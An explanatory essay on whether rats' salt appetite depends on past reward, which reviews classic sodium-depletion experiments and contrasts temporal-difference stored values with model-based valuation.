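# Innate drives that do not depend on past reward, and how a genome can steer a learned model of the world

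## Drives, rewards and learned predictions

Animals look for the substances they need to survive when they run short of them. Much of this behaviour is learned, as when a hungry dog returns to the kitchen where it ate yesterday. But some of it appears the first time the need arises, so it can't come from experience. Sodium is the standard example. Laboratory chow contains plenty of it, so a laboratory rat can live its whole life without a shortage. When experimenters create one, the rat searches for salt, and will even approach a signal that had previously been paired only with a disgustingly strong salt solution. No earlier meal can have taught the rat that salt relieves a lack of sodium, so it must inherit something that guides it. What it inherits is a puzzle, because a genome can hardly contain a description of the cage, the bottle or the signal that this particular rat has learned to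 connect with salt.

### Needs and drives

A need state is a bodily condition, such as a lack of sodium or water, that the brain detects and that changes behaviour. A drive is the tendency to seek and consume whatever would correct the need state. When sodium runs low, the hormones angiotensin II and aldosterone signal the shortage to the brain, and the animal seeks and eats more salt, a drive called sodium appetite. Experimenters can produce the same state within a day by injecting deoxycorticosterone, a hormone related to aldosterone, and furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium.

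Need states also change how pleasant things are. Food is more pleasant when a person is hungry, and coolness is more pleasant when they are hot. Physiologists call this alliesthesia. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) gives the example of seawater, which tastes nasty until the drinker lacks sodium. The psychologist Frederick Toates proposed in the 1980s that need states also affect signals of food or drink, so that the smell of a bakery is more attractive before lunch than after it. If so, the value of a thing to an animal can change even when the thing itself and everything the animal has learned about it stay the same.

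### Cues, actions and stored values

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning about rewards. In Pavlovian learning, the animal learns that one event predicts another. The predicting event is the cue: a tone, say, that comes before food. The animal then responds to the cue whether or not responding does any good. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe this as a trade. Evolution has already done the searching for an action that usually suits the occasion, and the animal pays for the saving with inflexibility. The response also depends on what is coming. Pigeons peck a key differently when it predicts food than when it predicts water. (The resemblance has limits. A hungry rat that has learned that the arrival of another rat means food doesn't try to eat the other rat; it approaches and grooms it.)

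In instrumental learning, an animal learns that one of its actions produces an event. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that they could escape by working a latch or a string. Cats did not evolve to work latches, but over repeated trials their escape times fell from about 300 seconds to 6 or 7.

Reinforcement learning, a field that computer science and psychology share, turns such findings into procedures. Its simplest methods keep one number for each situation, a stored value, which estimates how much reward will follow from there on. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the basic rule for learning these numbers, the temporal-difference update:

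V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and V(s) and V(s′) are their stored values. The reward received between s and s′ is r, which is negative if the event is unpleasant. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step size a, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and one that uses slightly more information.

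Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage and a squirt of very salty water follows, with r = −1. Let a be 0.1 and g be 0.9, let every value start at 0, and let nothing rewarding or punishing follow the squirt. The first pairing changes V(lever) to 0 + 0.1 × [−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = −0.1. The second changes it to −0.19, and after many more it settles close to −1. If a buzzer then starts to sound before the lever appears, the buzzer's value falls from 0 to 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0] = −0.09, although no salt arrives during the buzzer itself. The buzzer's value changes because the rule updates each estimate using the one that follows it. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive, gets stuck in traffic, and raises the estimate towards 50 minutes without waiting to get home.

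When the rat first runs short of sodium, V(lever) is still −1, because the update does not depend on the state of the body. If the lever appears and no salt follows, r is 0 and the value moves from −1 to −0.9. With further repetitions, the value rises towards 0 but never passes it. A rat that used only this rule might eventually stop avoiding the lever, but it would have no reason to approach it. *Reward Bases* (2024), a modelling paper on how animals learn about several types of reward, likewise concludes that rats that have never found salt rewarding have had no opportunity to revise their stored values.

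One way to patch the rule is to keep a separate set of values for each need state. Dayan and Berridge write V(s, m) for the value of situation s in need state m, and note that learning in one need state leaves the values for any other undetermined. For a need the animal has never had, the entry for the lever is either blank or copied from an earlier state, and in every earlier state the lever was bad. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) instead uses the current need to set a factor κ, which adjusts the reward part of a stored value when the cue reappears, either by multiplying it or by adding log κ to it. Multiplying by a positive κ can't make a negative value positive, but adding a large enough log κ can, which makes the salt lever attractive at once.

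That reproduces the behaviour, but it assumes what needs explaining, as Dayan and Berridge later argued (Berridge had worked on both papers). To raise the value of the salt lever and leave a sugar lever alone, the brain must have kept a record of which lever leads to salt, and a number alone doesn't contain that record.

### Planning with a world model

Animals can build a world model, a record of what follows what, without any reward. In 1929 the psychologist H. C. Blodgett let rats run through a maze with no food in it. They seemed to learn little, but once food appeared in the goal box, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have been learning the layout all along.

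An animal with a world model can calculate a value at the moment it needs one:

V(s, m) = r(s, m) + g × (the average of V(s′, m) over the situations likely to follow s)

The model supplies the likely successors, which the animal can have learned in any need state. The other ingredient, r(s, m), is the worth of what happens in situation s to an animal in need state m. When m changes, every value that depends on it changes too, with no new experience of the lever. The drawback is that looking several steps ahead means working through a branching tree of possibilities, whereas a stored value is ready immediately. Dayan and Berridge see these opposite strengths as a good reason for one brain to have both methods.

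The planner still needs a value for r(s, m) when m is a new need. In the framework that *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* sets out, a planner combines the outcomes it predicts with "separately learned" information about what those outcomes are currently worth. A rat can't have learned this information for a need it has never had. Dayan and Berridge picture the outcomes as leaves on the tree, and a tree built from the rat's own experience would include only its unpleasant memories of strong salt, with no leaf for "nice saltiness". Blodgett's rats didn't face this difficulty, because they already knew what food was worth to a hungry rat and only had to learn where to find it. The sodium-deficient rat already knows where the salt is, but what the salt is worth to it has changed.

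In *A normative perspective on motivation*, Niv, Joel and Dayan treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to utilities. The mapping must include a utility for salt when the animal lacks sodium. The animal can learn this utility by eating salt while it lacks sodium and finding out how good it is, which psychologists call incentive learning. Otherwise, the utility must exist before this experience or be derived from something that does.

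Some inherited contribution is unavoidable, since even the temporal-difference rule needs a source for its reward term, r. In artificial intelligence, an engineer writes the reward function, as Hamidi and Deacon (2026) note in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. For animals, they describe theories that derive reward from the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and acidity around set points, but these theories leave the origin of the set points to evolution. It would not be surprising, then, if a sodium-deficient rat innately found its first mouthful of salt rewarding, but what it does before that mouthful is harder to explain.

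### Four things that could be innate

"The rat has an innate drive for salt" could mean several things, and a species might inherit some of them and have to learn the rest:

1. Detecting the need. The brain responds to the shortage itself, through hormones or through nerve cells that sense the blood, and behaviour changes as a result.
2. Recognising the remedy. Some taste, smell or look picks out the substance that would help.
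3. Valuing the remedy in that need. The substance becomes worth having when, and because, the body lacks it.
4. Knowing which action obtains it. The animal licks, approaches, digs or presses without first having to find out that this works.

An animal that detected a sodium deficit but couldn't recognize salt would feel unwell and have no idea what to eat. A rat with normal sodium levels can recognize salt and tell it from sugar, but doesn't value it. Recognition and valuation together make up what *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, calls "an innate link" between the need for sodium and its taste. A genome could plausibly build this link, because the taste of sodium arrives through the same receptors in every rat. But only this rat's world model connects the lever on the left-hand wall to salt, so any inherited valuation of salt has to reach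 the lever through something learned.

Knowing which action to take can also be partly innate. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour count Pavlovian responses among the ready-made behaviours that evolution has given even the simplest organisms. A rat that walks up to a salt cue and nibbles it is using one of these responses. To press a lever for salt, however, the rat has to learn what the lever does, and a change in the value of salt may not carry over as easily to such an action. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, the second of which is wired mainly by the genome. He opens *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* with two findings about how changes in value affect behaviour, which seem to contradict each other.

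### How to test for an innate valuation

If a sodium-deficient rat drinks salt water eagerly, it may have learned to do so from reward, by trying some and feeling better. To rule this out, an experimenter has to arrange three things.

To test whether a drive works without past reward, an experiment must use a need the animal has never had before. Sodium suits this far better than food, because every rat has been hungry. Dayan and Berridge point out that every rat has also kept eating as it filled up, so it has had the chance to learn what food is worth at different levels of hunger.

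The animal must also have encountered the cue when it did not need salt. Pairing the cue with salt that the animal finds neutral or disgusting at the time gives the cue a stored value of zero or less. Any later attraction to the cue contradicts that value.

Finally, the experimenter withholds the outcome from the onset of the need until the test ends, which psychologists call testing in extinction. Because no salt follows the cue, the rat can't discover during the test that salt has become pleasant. It can learn only that the cue no longer predicts anything, which weakens its response, so the earliest presentations are the most informative. Zhang and colleagues used a strict version of this test when recording from the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain that responds to rewards and their cues. The response to the salt cue had to rise the first time the cue appeared in the new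 state, before the rat had tasted salt again. They also trained the rats with one cue that predicted sugar and another that predicted nothing. General excitement would increase the response to all three cues, while sodium need should increase only the response to the salt cue.

An animal that passes the test cannot have learned the detection or the valuation by experiencing the need. The rat tasted salt during training, so the test doesn't show whether a rat that had never tasted salt would recognize it at the first lick. Whether the action needs training depends on what the experimenter measures, since pressing a lever does and approaching a cue may not. Calling an ability "innate" means that the animal can do without the specific experience that would otherwise have to teach it. The ability need not be present at birth, and it may still depend on normal growth and plenty of other experience.

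### What "reward-independent" means

A drive is reward-independent if it doesn't depend on earlier reward in the animal's life. The rat need never have benefited from eating salt. It still has to learn what the cue predicts, and once it has tasted salt while short of it, salt acts as an ordinary reward and stored values can start to update.

The term also implies nothing about which parts of the brain are involved. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that figures in most accounts of reward, shows the need for caution. The activity of dopamine cells closely resembles the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule, and many researchers regard it as the brain's version of that signal. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that "reward" covers several processes that experimenters can separate: the pleasure of a taste, learning about it, and the motivation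 to get it. They destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. The rats still made the normal facial reactions to sugar and to bitter quinine, and they could still learn to dislike a taste. Yet rats with damage this extensive typically starve even when food is available, unless someone feeds them.

The evidence that dopamine drives salt appetite is mixed. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the response of dopamine cells to the taste of salt depended on the animal's sodium balance, and that shutting down the nucleus accumbens weakened the motivation for salt. Blocking only the dopamine receptors there did not change salt appetite, although the same drug affected how much water the animals drank. Dopamine may still matter for salt appetite elsewhere in the brain, since the drug reached only one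 of the brain areas where dopamine acts.

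## Salt hunger in rats that had never lacked salt

The adrenal glands make aldosterone, which lets the kidneys take sodium back before it leaves the body in urine. A rat without these glands constantly loses sodium and dies unless it finds a lot of salt. In 1936 Curt Richter removed the adrenal glands from rats and offered them salt solutions. The rats promptly drank more of both a 1% and a 3% solution, which replaced the sodium they were losing and kept them alive. *Salt appetite*, Stellar's lecture on several decades of this research, also recounts a case that Richter published with a colleague in 1940. A three-year-old boy licked the salt off crackers and bacon and left the food. When he discovered the salt shaker he ate salt by the teaspoonful, and his first word was "salt". Because he ate poorly otherwise, his family took him to a hospital, which put him on a low-salt diet. Tumours had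 destroyed his adrenal glands, and he died within a week.

Neither case shows whether the craving is instinctive or learned from the relief that salt brings. Richter measured how much the rats drank over 24 hours, which is long enough for a rat to try some salt, absorb it and feel better. The boy had even longer to learn that salt helped him.

Alan Epstein and Eliot Stellar tried to distinguish between the two explanations in an experiment published in 1955. They let the sodium deficit build up in rats without adrenal glands, then gave them salt solution for one hour. The rats immediately started drinking large amounts. They also drank more than normal rats at every concentration, from the weak solutions that rats like anyway to the strong ones that they usually refuse. Epstein and Stellar concluded that the appetite was innate. The rats had much less time to learn in an hour than they would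 have had in a day, but they could still have learned something.

### The experiments in George Wolf's chapter

In a short chapter published in 1969, the psychologist George Wolf used three experiments to try to show that sodium-deficient rats recognize sodium by taste without having learned to, that their behaviour is more than a reflex, and that they look for salt before they have tasted any (Spector, 2015, *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*).

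In 1965, Handal tested whether sodium-deficient rats recognize sodium. He made rats deficient by injecting formalin under the skin. Formalin damages tissue so that fluid leaves the blood vessels, and the resulting fall in blood volume triggers salt appetite (Stouffer, 2006, *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*). Handal gave each group of rats one solution and recorded how much they licked it. Some got sodium chloride (table salt) at about the concentration of the body's own fluids, which rats normally like, and others got a stronger solution, which they normally avoid. Both groups were licking vigorously within seconds of their first sample, as was a group given sodium bicarbonate. Rats given potassium chloride or calcium chloride hardly licked at all, and neither did rats with normal sodium levels that were given table salt.

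Relief during the test can't explain the licking, because a rat can't absorb enough sodium in a few seconds to feel any. Neither can thirst or general discomfort, since the rats given potassium and calcium had received the same treatment. Sodium bicarbonate and table salt have only sodium in common. The rats may well have known the taste of sodium from their chow, but Spector considers it safe to assume that they had never drunk a pure salt solution or recovered from a sodium deficiency by eating salt.

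Other experiments confirm that the rats rely on taste. Deficient rats treat lithium salts almost exactly like table salt, even though lithium chloride makes them sick. When the drug amiloride blocks a channel through which sodium enters some taste cells, depletion no longer increases licking for sodium. Morrison and Young, in *Taste control over sodium intake in sodium deficient rats*, offered deficient rats a sodium chloride solution and a sodium carbonate solution that normal rats find very similar in taste. The deficient rats accepted equal amounts of each, although the sodium chloride solution contained five times as much sodium. If they had been responding to the sodium they absorbed, they should have needed far less of the sodium chloride solution.

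Rats without adrenal glands drink large amounts of salt solution even when none of it reaches the gut. Stouffer describes a 1969 experiment in which Mook gave such rats an opening in the gullet, so that the solution they drank never got into the body, while a tube delivered water to the stomach. What happens after swallowing does help rats stop drinking. In another experiment, they drank less salt solution if they had received saline directly into the stomach ten hours earlier. The inherited link between the need for salt and its taste takes time to develop. Leshem and colleagues found in 1994 that sodium-deprived rats become able to tell sodium from other salts between 3 and 18 days of age.

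Handal's results don't show how much of the behaviour is a reflex. When a solution is placed in a rat's mouth, the rat responds with tongue movements, without having to search or choose. In 1984 Berridge and colleagues found that a strong salt solution normally made rats alternate between licking and gaping, a sign of disgust. When the rats became sodium-deficient for the first time, they only licked. A rat could conceivably inherit only this reaction, and it would then drink salt it came across but never look for it.

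To test this, Quartermain, Miller and Wolf (1967) first trained rats to press a bar for water, an action no rat performs by reflex. Then they depleted the rats of sodium and gave them unlimited water but no sodium. The next day the bar delivered salt solution at the concentration of body fluids. Depleted rats pressed it at very high rates, and the more depleted they were, the more they pressed. Rats with normal sodium levels pressed very little for salt, and depleted rats pressed very little if the bar still gave water.

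The difference appeared within 10 minutes, before the rats had received enough salt to correct their deficit. They also did most of their pressing with no salt on their tongues, so the taste was not directly triggering each press. Wolf concluded that salt appetite is a motivated behaviour. The psychologist Philip Teitelbaum had proposed that a behaviour counts as motivated if an animal will perform an arbitrary learned action to obtain its goal, and salt appetite meets that standard.

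Stellar reports that rats whose forebrain no longer communicates with the brainstem don't swallow more salt solution or react more favourably to it when they become short of sodium. Such rats still swallow sugar solution when hungry and refuse it when full, so their brainstem can produce the movements and adjust them to a need. Adjusting them to a need for sodium requires the forebrain.

But the rats in the bar-pressing experiment tasted salt soon after they began. If their deficiency made the taste pleasant, it could have rewarded their first few presses and led them to press more. An innate liking for the taste, combined with ordinary reward learning, would then be enough to explain their behavior.

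### Pressing for salt that never comes

Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) trained six groups of thirsty rats, none of them short of sodium, to press a bar for a drink. Three groups got drinks containing different sodium salts, and the other three got potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. After this training, the experimenters depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives, let them drink as much water as they liked, and returned them to the bar, which now delivered nothing.

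Sodium-depleted rats that had earlier received a sodium salt from the bar pressed it two to three times as often as those that had received anything else, regardless of which sodium salt it was. Two other groups, one trained with table salt and one with water, took the same test with normal sodium levels and pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never received sodium from the bar.

No rat tasted salt during the test, so a newly pleasant taste can't have rewarded the pressing. Depletion might have made the rats restless, but then it should have increased pressing in all the depleted groups. Nor was salt solution simply a better reward during training, since in that case the rats with normal sodium levels that had trained with it would have pressed more too. (Khavari and Eisman repeated the experiment in 1971 and added sugar solution, which rats certainly like. Rats that lacked nothing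 pressed no longer for it than for water or salt once the bar stopped working.)

The result is hard to explain with stored values. Thirst was the rats' only need during training, and all the drinks relieved it, so any value the bar acquired came from relieving thirst. Yet the rats behaved as if they had also recorded which bar led to the taste of sodium. This record had no visible effect until they needed sodium. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Blodgett's maze experiment is the classic example.

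Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats still had to learn a lot, including how to press the bar and what came out of it. They may have connected sodium with the action, or with the bar and its surroundings, as Dickinson and Nicholas argued in a follow-up. And in training the salt had been a drink that a thirsty rat would work for, so the experiment doesn't show that a need can overturn a dislike. Stricker and Wilson reported a result of that kind in 1970. Rats that had learned an aversion to salt solution drank as much of it as rats without the aversion once they were sodium-deprived. However, those rats could taste the salt as they drank.

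Rats also show latent learning about salt in experiments without bars. Coldwell and Tordoff gave rats two flavoured foods, one salted and one unsalted. The rats had normal sodium levels and ate more of the unsalted food. When they later became sodium-deficient, they preferred the flavour that had accompanied the salt. The same researchers also got the bar-pressing result with calcium in place of sodium, which suggests that rats have such a system for more than one mineral.

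Rats can also remember where salt was. Damage to the part of the thalamus that relays taste normally prevents a salt-deficient rat from drinking more salt solution. In 1984 Paulus and colleagues let rats drink salt solution before the operation and found that they did drink more afterwards, but only if the solution was in the same place. In a later experiment, 30 seconds of drinking before the operation was enough. Memory of the location apparently made up for the taste signal that the damage had disrupted.

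### Choosing the place where salt used to be

Bar pressing makes it harder to find out which parts of the brain do this. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, makes rats press more in general, which can hide an effect on what they remember. Eric Stouffer and Norman White of McGill University therefore designed a test in which the rat only has to walk. They published the behavioural experiments as *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), and Stouffer's thesis gives the details.

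The box had two compartments that looked, felt and smelled different. One had black and white stripes and a wire mesh floor, and the other had black walls and wood chips. Thirsty rats spent 30 minutes in one compartment with salt solution to drink, and the next day 30 minutes in the other with water. They went through this two-day cycle four times. The solution was about 1.25% salt, a strength that thirsty rats drank as readily as water. Stouffer and White turned the whole box around between sessions so that the rats had to identify the compartments by what was inside them. Then half of the rats ate a diet almost free of sodium for two weeks. For the test, each rat started in a small grey area between the compartments and could move freely for 20 minutes, with nothing to drink.

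Sodium-deprived rats spent more time in the compartment where they had drunk salt. Rats that were only thirsty spent more time where they had drunk water. Two other groups that had drunk water in both compartments showed no preference, whether or not they were sodium-deprived, so the deficiency did not make either compartment attractive by itself. Afterwards the experimenters measured how much more salt solution each rat drank than it had during training. This measure of need accounted for about 46% of the variation in preference, and the most deprived rats generally spent the most time on the salt side.

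In a second experiment, Stouffer and White used the drug furosemide to produce the deficiency in two days. After the test, they restored the rats' sodium, gave them one more pair of training sessions and swapped the two groups' treatments. The rats that had preferred the water side while their sodium was normal now preferred the salt side, during their first deficiency. The other rats had already been deficient once and had since drunk salt, so they had had a chance to learn that it was good, but they went back to the water side when they no longer needed salt.

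That return looks different from what happened when Stouffer trained rats while they were sodium-deprived, so that the salt was a reward from the start. Those rats kept preferring the salt side even when he tested them with no sodium deficit. The comparison suggests that rats in the same box can become attached to a place where something good happened and can also learn that salt was there. The attachment persists after the need has gone, much as a stored value would, while the knowledge about salt affects behaviour only when the rats need it.

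Stouffer found that the two kinds of learning also depend on different connections to the hippocampus. Damage to the entorhinal cortex, which carries much of the information from the cortex to the hippocampus, impaired the latent learning about salt but not the rewarded kind. Damage to a bundle of fibres that links the hippocampus with structures below the cortex impaired only the rewarded kind. When he temporarily inactivated the ventral hippocampus during the test, sodium-deprived rats chose the water side, as if they had enough sodium. Stouffer interprets this to mean that the region uses information about the rat's need for sodium to retrieve the memory of where salt was. An older experiment by Wirsig and Grill fits his findings reasonably well. Latent learning in the bar-pressing task survived when they removed most of the neocortex, either before or after training, but they had spared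 the area that includes the entorhinal cortex.

### How much salt the rats drink

A rat could in principle inherit a system that measures its salt deficit and stops it eating salt once it has had enough. Neil Rowland of the University of Florida has tested how close rats come to this. One dose of furosemide makes an adult rat lose about 2 millimoles of sodium, the amount in a little over a tenth of a gram of table salt, and nearly all of the loss occurs within two hours. The experimenter therefore knows how much sodium the rat needs. *Matching salt intake to physiological need in rats using foraging protocols* (Rowland, 2007) reviews how closely rats' intake then matches that need.

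Rats given a concentrated salt solution 24 hours after the drug needed 6 or 7 millilitres to replace the salt they had lost. They drank about twice that in the first hour and kept drinking through the night. Other rats were given a solution one tenth as strong, so they needed 60 to 70 millilitres, too much to drink in an hour. These rats drank slowly and came much closer to the amount they needed. They were still somewhat short after 12 hours in the first test, but made up the loss within 12 hours when Rowland repeated it a week later. In a parallel experiment, blood measurements returned to normal at about the point where the rats had replaced the lost salt.

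Effort has a similar effect. In one experiment, each sip of concentrated solution required more bar presses than the one before, and the rats could stop whenever they liked. They drank less than half as much as rats with free access, and stopped close to their estimated deficit. Rowland suggests that natural selection may have favoured taking too much when salt is easy to get. Salt is rarely easy to get in the wild, because salt licks can be far away and probably attract predators. Whatever the reason, rats evidently don't inherit a fixed target for how much to drink under all conditions.

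The appetite also lags behind the loss. Rowland and Morian tested rats 3, 12 and 24 hours after furosemide. The rats had lost the sodium by the first test, but they did not drink enough to replace it until about 12 hours after the drug, and after 24 hours they drank too much. The experimenters repeated the tests weekly to see whether the rats would learn to start earlier, but they did not. If the appetite came from learning that salt brings relief, one might expect it to start earlier after several rounds of need and relief.

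Aldosterone rose over the same 12 hours, so it was an obvious candidate for the cause. Jalowiec (1971) had found that rats replaced exactly what they had lost if their aldosterone did not rise until after the loss. He proposed that extra aldosterone strengthens the appetite and makes rats drink more than they need. But when Rowland and Morian used the drug metyrapone to stop aldosterone from rising, the rats' appetite did not change.

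### Could ordinary rats have learned it earlier?

Weisinger and Woods (1971), in *Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite*, gave a reason to doubt an assumption behind all of these experiments, that a laboratory rat has never been short of sodium before the experimenter makes it so. They injected rats with aldosterone, which makes them drink strong salt solution even when they are not short of sodium. Both domestic and wild rats responded as expected, but rats that had had constant access to saline since birth developed the appetite only after they had spent some time without it.

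Weisinger and Woods suggested that rats normally learn the connection while growing up. Whenever a young rat runs slightly low on sodium, its aldosterone rises and it consumes some sodium. After enough of these episodes, a rise in aldosterone alone makes the rat want salt. A rat with constant access to saline never runs slightly low, so it never learns the connection. If this is how sodium appetite develops in general, the rats in Wolf's chapter were facing a severe version of a need they had already met many times, and their latent learning about the bar would not be evidence about innate values.

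This explanation is hard to reconcile with Richter's rats and Epstein and Stellar's, which craved salt even though they had no adrenal glands and therefore no aldosterone. In the metyrapone experiment, the appetite was likewise unchanged in rats whose aldosterone could not rise. Stellar also describes how damage to the medial amygdala, a region where aldosterone acts, abolished the appetite produced by aldosterone injections but not the appetite that follows a real sodium loss. Findings from rats injected with aldosterone may therefore not apply to rats that lack sodium.

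Aldosterone seems to contribute to the normal appetite, though. When Epstein's group blocked its receptors in the brains of depleted rats, the rats drank about half as much salt, so about half of the appetite remained without aldosterone. Blocking the production of angiotensin II in the brain also halved their intake, and blocking both hormones eliminated it. These findings are hard to reconcile with the metyrapone result, and Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, still describes both hormones as pivotal.

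The learning hypothesis could also apply to angiotensin, which young rats might learn to associate with salt. The evidence against aldosterone doesn't exclude this, but the association would be hard to learn. A young rat eating chow gets its sodium together with starch, protein and many other minerals, and any benefit comes some time after the taste. To behave like Handal's rats, it would have to work out that the useful part was sodium rather than potassium or calcium.

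Constant access to saline may also have affected the rats in some way other than sparing them small shortages. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, gave adult rats nothing to drink but a 2% salt solution for one day. A week later, and again after five weeks, these rats preferred water to a weak salt solution that rats usually like. Salty food did not have this effect. Perhaps growing up with saline changed rats in a comparable way, rather than depriving them of a chance to learn. The comparison is far from perfect, because Greenwood and colleagues forced their rats to drink the solution and then tested them without a sodium deficiency. Their rats' dislike also lasted through weeks of drinking plain water, whereas Weisinger and Woods's rats developed an appetite after a period without saline. A better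 test would raise rats with saline always available and then deplete them of sodium, instead of injecting a hormone. If they licked sodium within seconds and ignored potassium, small shortages in infancy could not explain their appetite.

### Shortages that strengthen the appetite

Experience changes sodium appetite, but not necessarily by teaching the rat that salt is good. *Neuroendocrine factors in salt appetite* (Stellar and Epstein, 1991) describes rats that were depleted of sodium with furosemide and a low-salt diet, then given a 3% salt solution for two hours. After a second depletion a week later, they drank nearly twice as much. Intake levelled off by the third depletion. The rats also began to drink more salt solution between depletions, when they did not need it. Females drank about twice as much as males and responded more strongly to repeated depletion, possibly because pregnancy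 and nursing use up a lot of sodium.

The experimenters tested the simplest explanation, that the rats had learned during the first depletion that salt solution relieves a deficit. They gave some rats no solution the first time and let them recover by eating their normal diet. These rats also drank the larger amount at the second depletion, but they had eaten salty chow while deficient and might have learned something from that. Another group received aldosterone and an injection of angiotensin into the brain instead of a first depletion. These rats had no salt deficit to relieve, yet a week later, at their first real depletion, they drank as much as rats that had been depleted once before.

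The hormones thus seem to make the brain more sensitive to later shortages, whether or not the animal benefits from salt in between. Stellar mentions a lasting increase in the brain's angiotensin receptors as a possible mechanism. Experience can therefore change an innate drive without any reward, and the drive can differ between two animals that have learned exactly the same things about salt.

Not every experiment finds this strengthening. Rowland's rats drank no more of the concentrated solution at a second depletion, and Leshem and colleagues reported in 2004 that the effect varies with the rats' strain and sex. Still, *Salt need needs investigation*, a review that compares animals with people, reports that making up a salt deficit often increases salt appetite for life. The evidence for people is much weaker. According to the review, no reliable study has found that salt-deficient people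 spontaneously want salt, and the change that makes strong salt taste good to a deficient rat is "vestigial at best" in humans. The boy Richter described did want salt badly, but he had had plenty of time to notice that it made him feel better.

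## The Dead Sea salt experiment

The rats in the bar-pressing and compartment experiments had willingly drunk the salt solution during training, so they had no dislike to overcome when they later looked for it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new need could reverse a strong dislike. They used a 9% table salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The Dead Sea contains about as much table salt, along with other salts. Rats usually refuse to drink anything that salty, so the experimenters squirted it into their mouths through an implanted tube.

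### Three levers

Before each squirt of salt, a metal lever slid out of the cage wall while a sound such as a tone played. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived when the lever withdrew. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of 17% sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats received the same squirts whatever they did to the levers.

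Over at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever, and some stayed pressed against the far wall while it was extended. They mostly ignored the third lever.

One night the experimenters injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, which gave them their first salt appetite. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although the percentage is so large partly because they had hardly touched it before. Most of them set off only when the lever came out, even if they had been far away a moment earlier, but one rat was already waiting at the slot. The rats treated the sugar lever as they had before and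 still almost never approached the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

Over 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws towards the end of the salt lever's appearance. Rats normally do this when they taste something pleasant, but these rats had nothing in their mouths.

Later that day the experimenters paired the lever with salt again. The rats now made about 40 times as many of these pleasure reactions to the salt as on any earlier day. Gaping and other signs of disgust fell to less than half their previous level but did not disappear. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. After five days with free access to salt, the rats saw the lever alone again and partly went back to avoiding it.

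Some of the approach behaviour may have come from practice. The rats had been approaching the sugar lever for days, and the experimenters had previously screened three quarters of them with another lever that predicted sugar pellets. Robinson and Berridge accept that this could have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive. But practice with levers can't explain why the rats chose the salt lever and ignored the third one. The screening also showed which rats tended to approach a lever that predicts food and which went to the food dish instead. Both kinds approached the salt lever equally.

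The experiment used only twelve rats, and later researchers have mostly modelled the result or studied related behaviour instead of repeating the experiment. But older experiments with flavours had similar results. Fudim, and separately Rescorla and Freberg, gave rats salt mixed with another flavour. When the rats later ran short of sodium for the first time, they sought out and drank liquid with that flavour, even though it no longer contained salt.

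### Why a stored value can't explain it

"Instant" in the paper's title refers to the rats' first sight of the lever in their new state. The rats had the whole night after the injection to develop an appetite for salt, which took about 12 hours in Rowland's experiments. This delay does not weaken the result, because the rats encountered neither the lever nor the salt during that time and so could not learn about either. Some retellings suggest a faster change. Byrnes, for instance, writes that the rats changed their behaviour "almost instantly upon injection".

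The temporal-difference rule makes a clear prediction for this experiment. Suppose each squirt of salt is worth −1 and the step size is 0.1. After 50 pairings the lever's stored value is −(1 − 0.9^50), or about −0.99. It is still −0.99 when the lever appears the next day. If each squirt were worth +1 from then on, the value after k squirts would be

V = 1 − 1.99 × 0.9^k

Six squirts would bring it to −0.06, and the seventh would make it positive. A larger step size would speed this up, but even with the maximum step size of 1, the rat would have to taste the salt once. The rats approached the lever before they had tasted any.

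The rule's prediction for the last test is also wrong. On the day of the salt appetite, the rats saw the lever ten times alone and then ten times with salt. Under the rule, the unrewarded presentations would have moved the stored value from −0.99 to −0.35, and the ten pleasant squirts would then have raised it to about +0.53. Nothing in the next five days would have lowered it, so the rats should have kept approaching the lever after their sodium recovered, but they partly returned to avoiding it. The avoidance may have been incomplete because they remembered the pleasant squirts, or because they had now seen the lever many times without salt. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

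### Activity in the brain

Amy Tindell, Berridge and colleagues had already found a similar change in single nerve cells in a 2009 experiment, the source of the ventral pallidum recordings mentioned earlier. The cues for salt, sugar and nothing were three different tones. During training, as Zhang and colleagues report, only the sugar tone made the cells fire strongly. After a night of sodium depletion, the salt tone made them fire as strongly as the sugar tone or more so, although the rats had not tasted salt since. The cells' response to the other two tones did not increase. Because a rat can't approach or nibble a tone, Dayan and Berridge take the firing to reflect the value of the cue and not the rat's movements.

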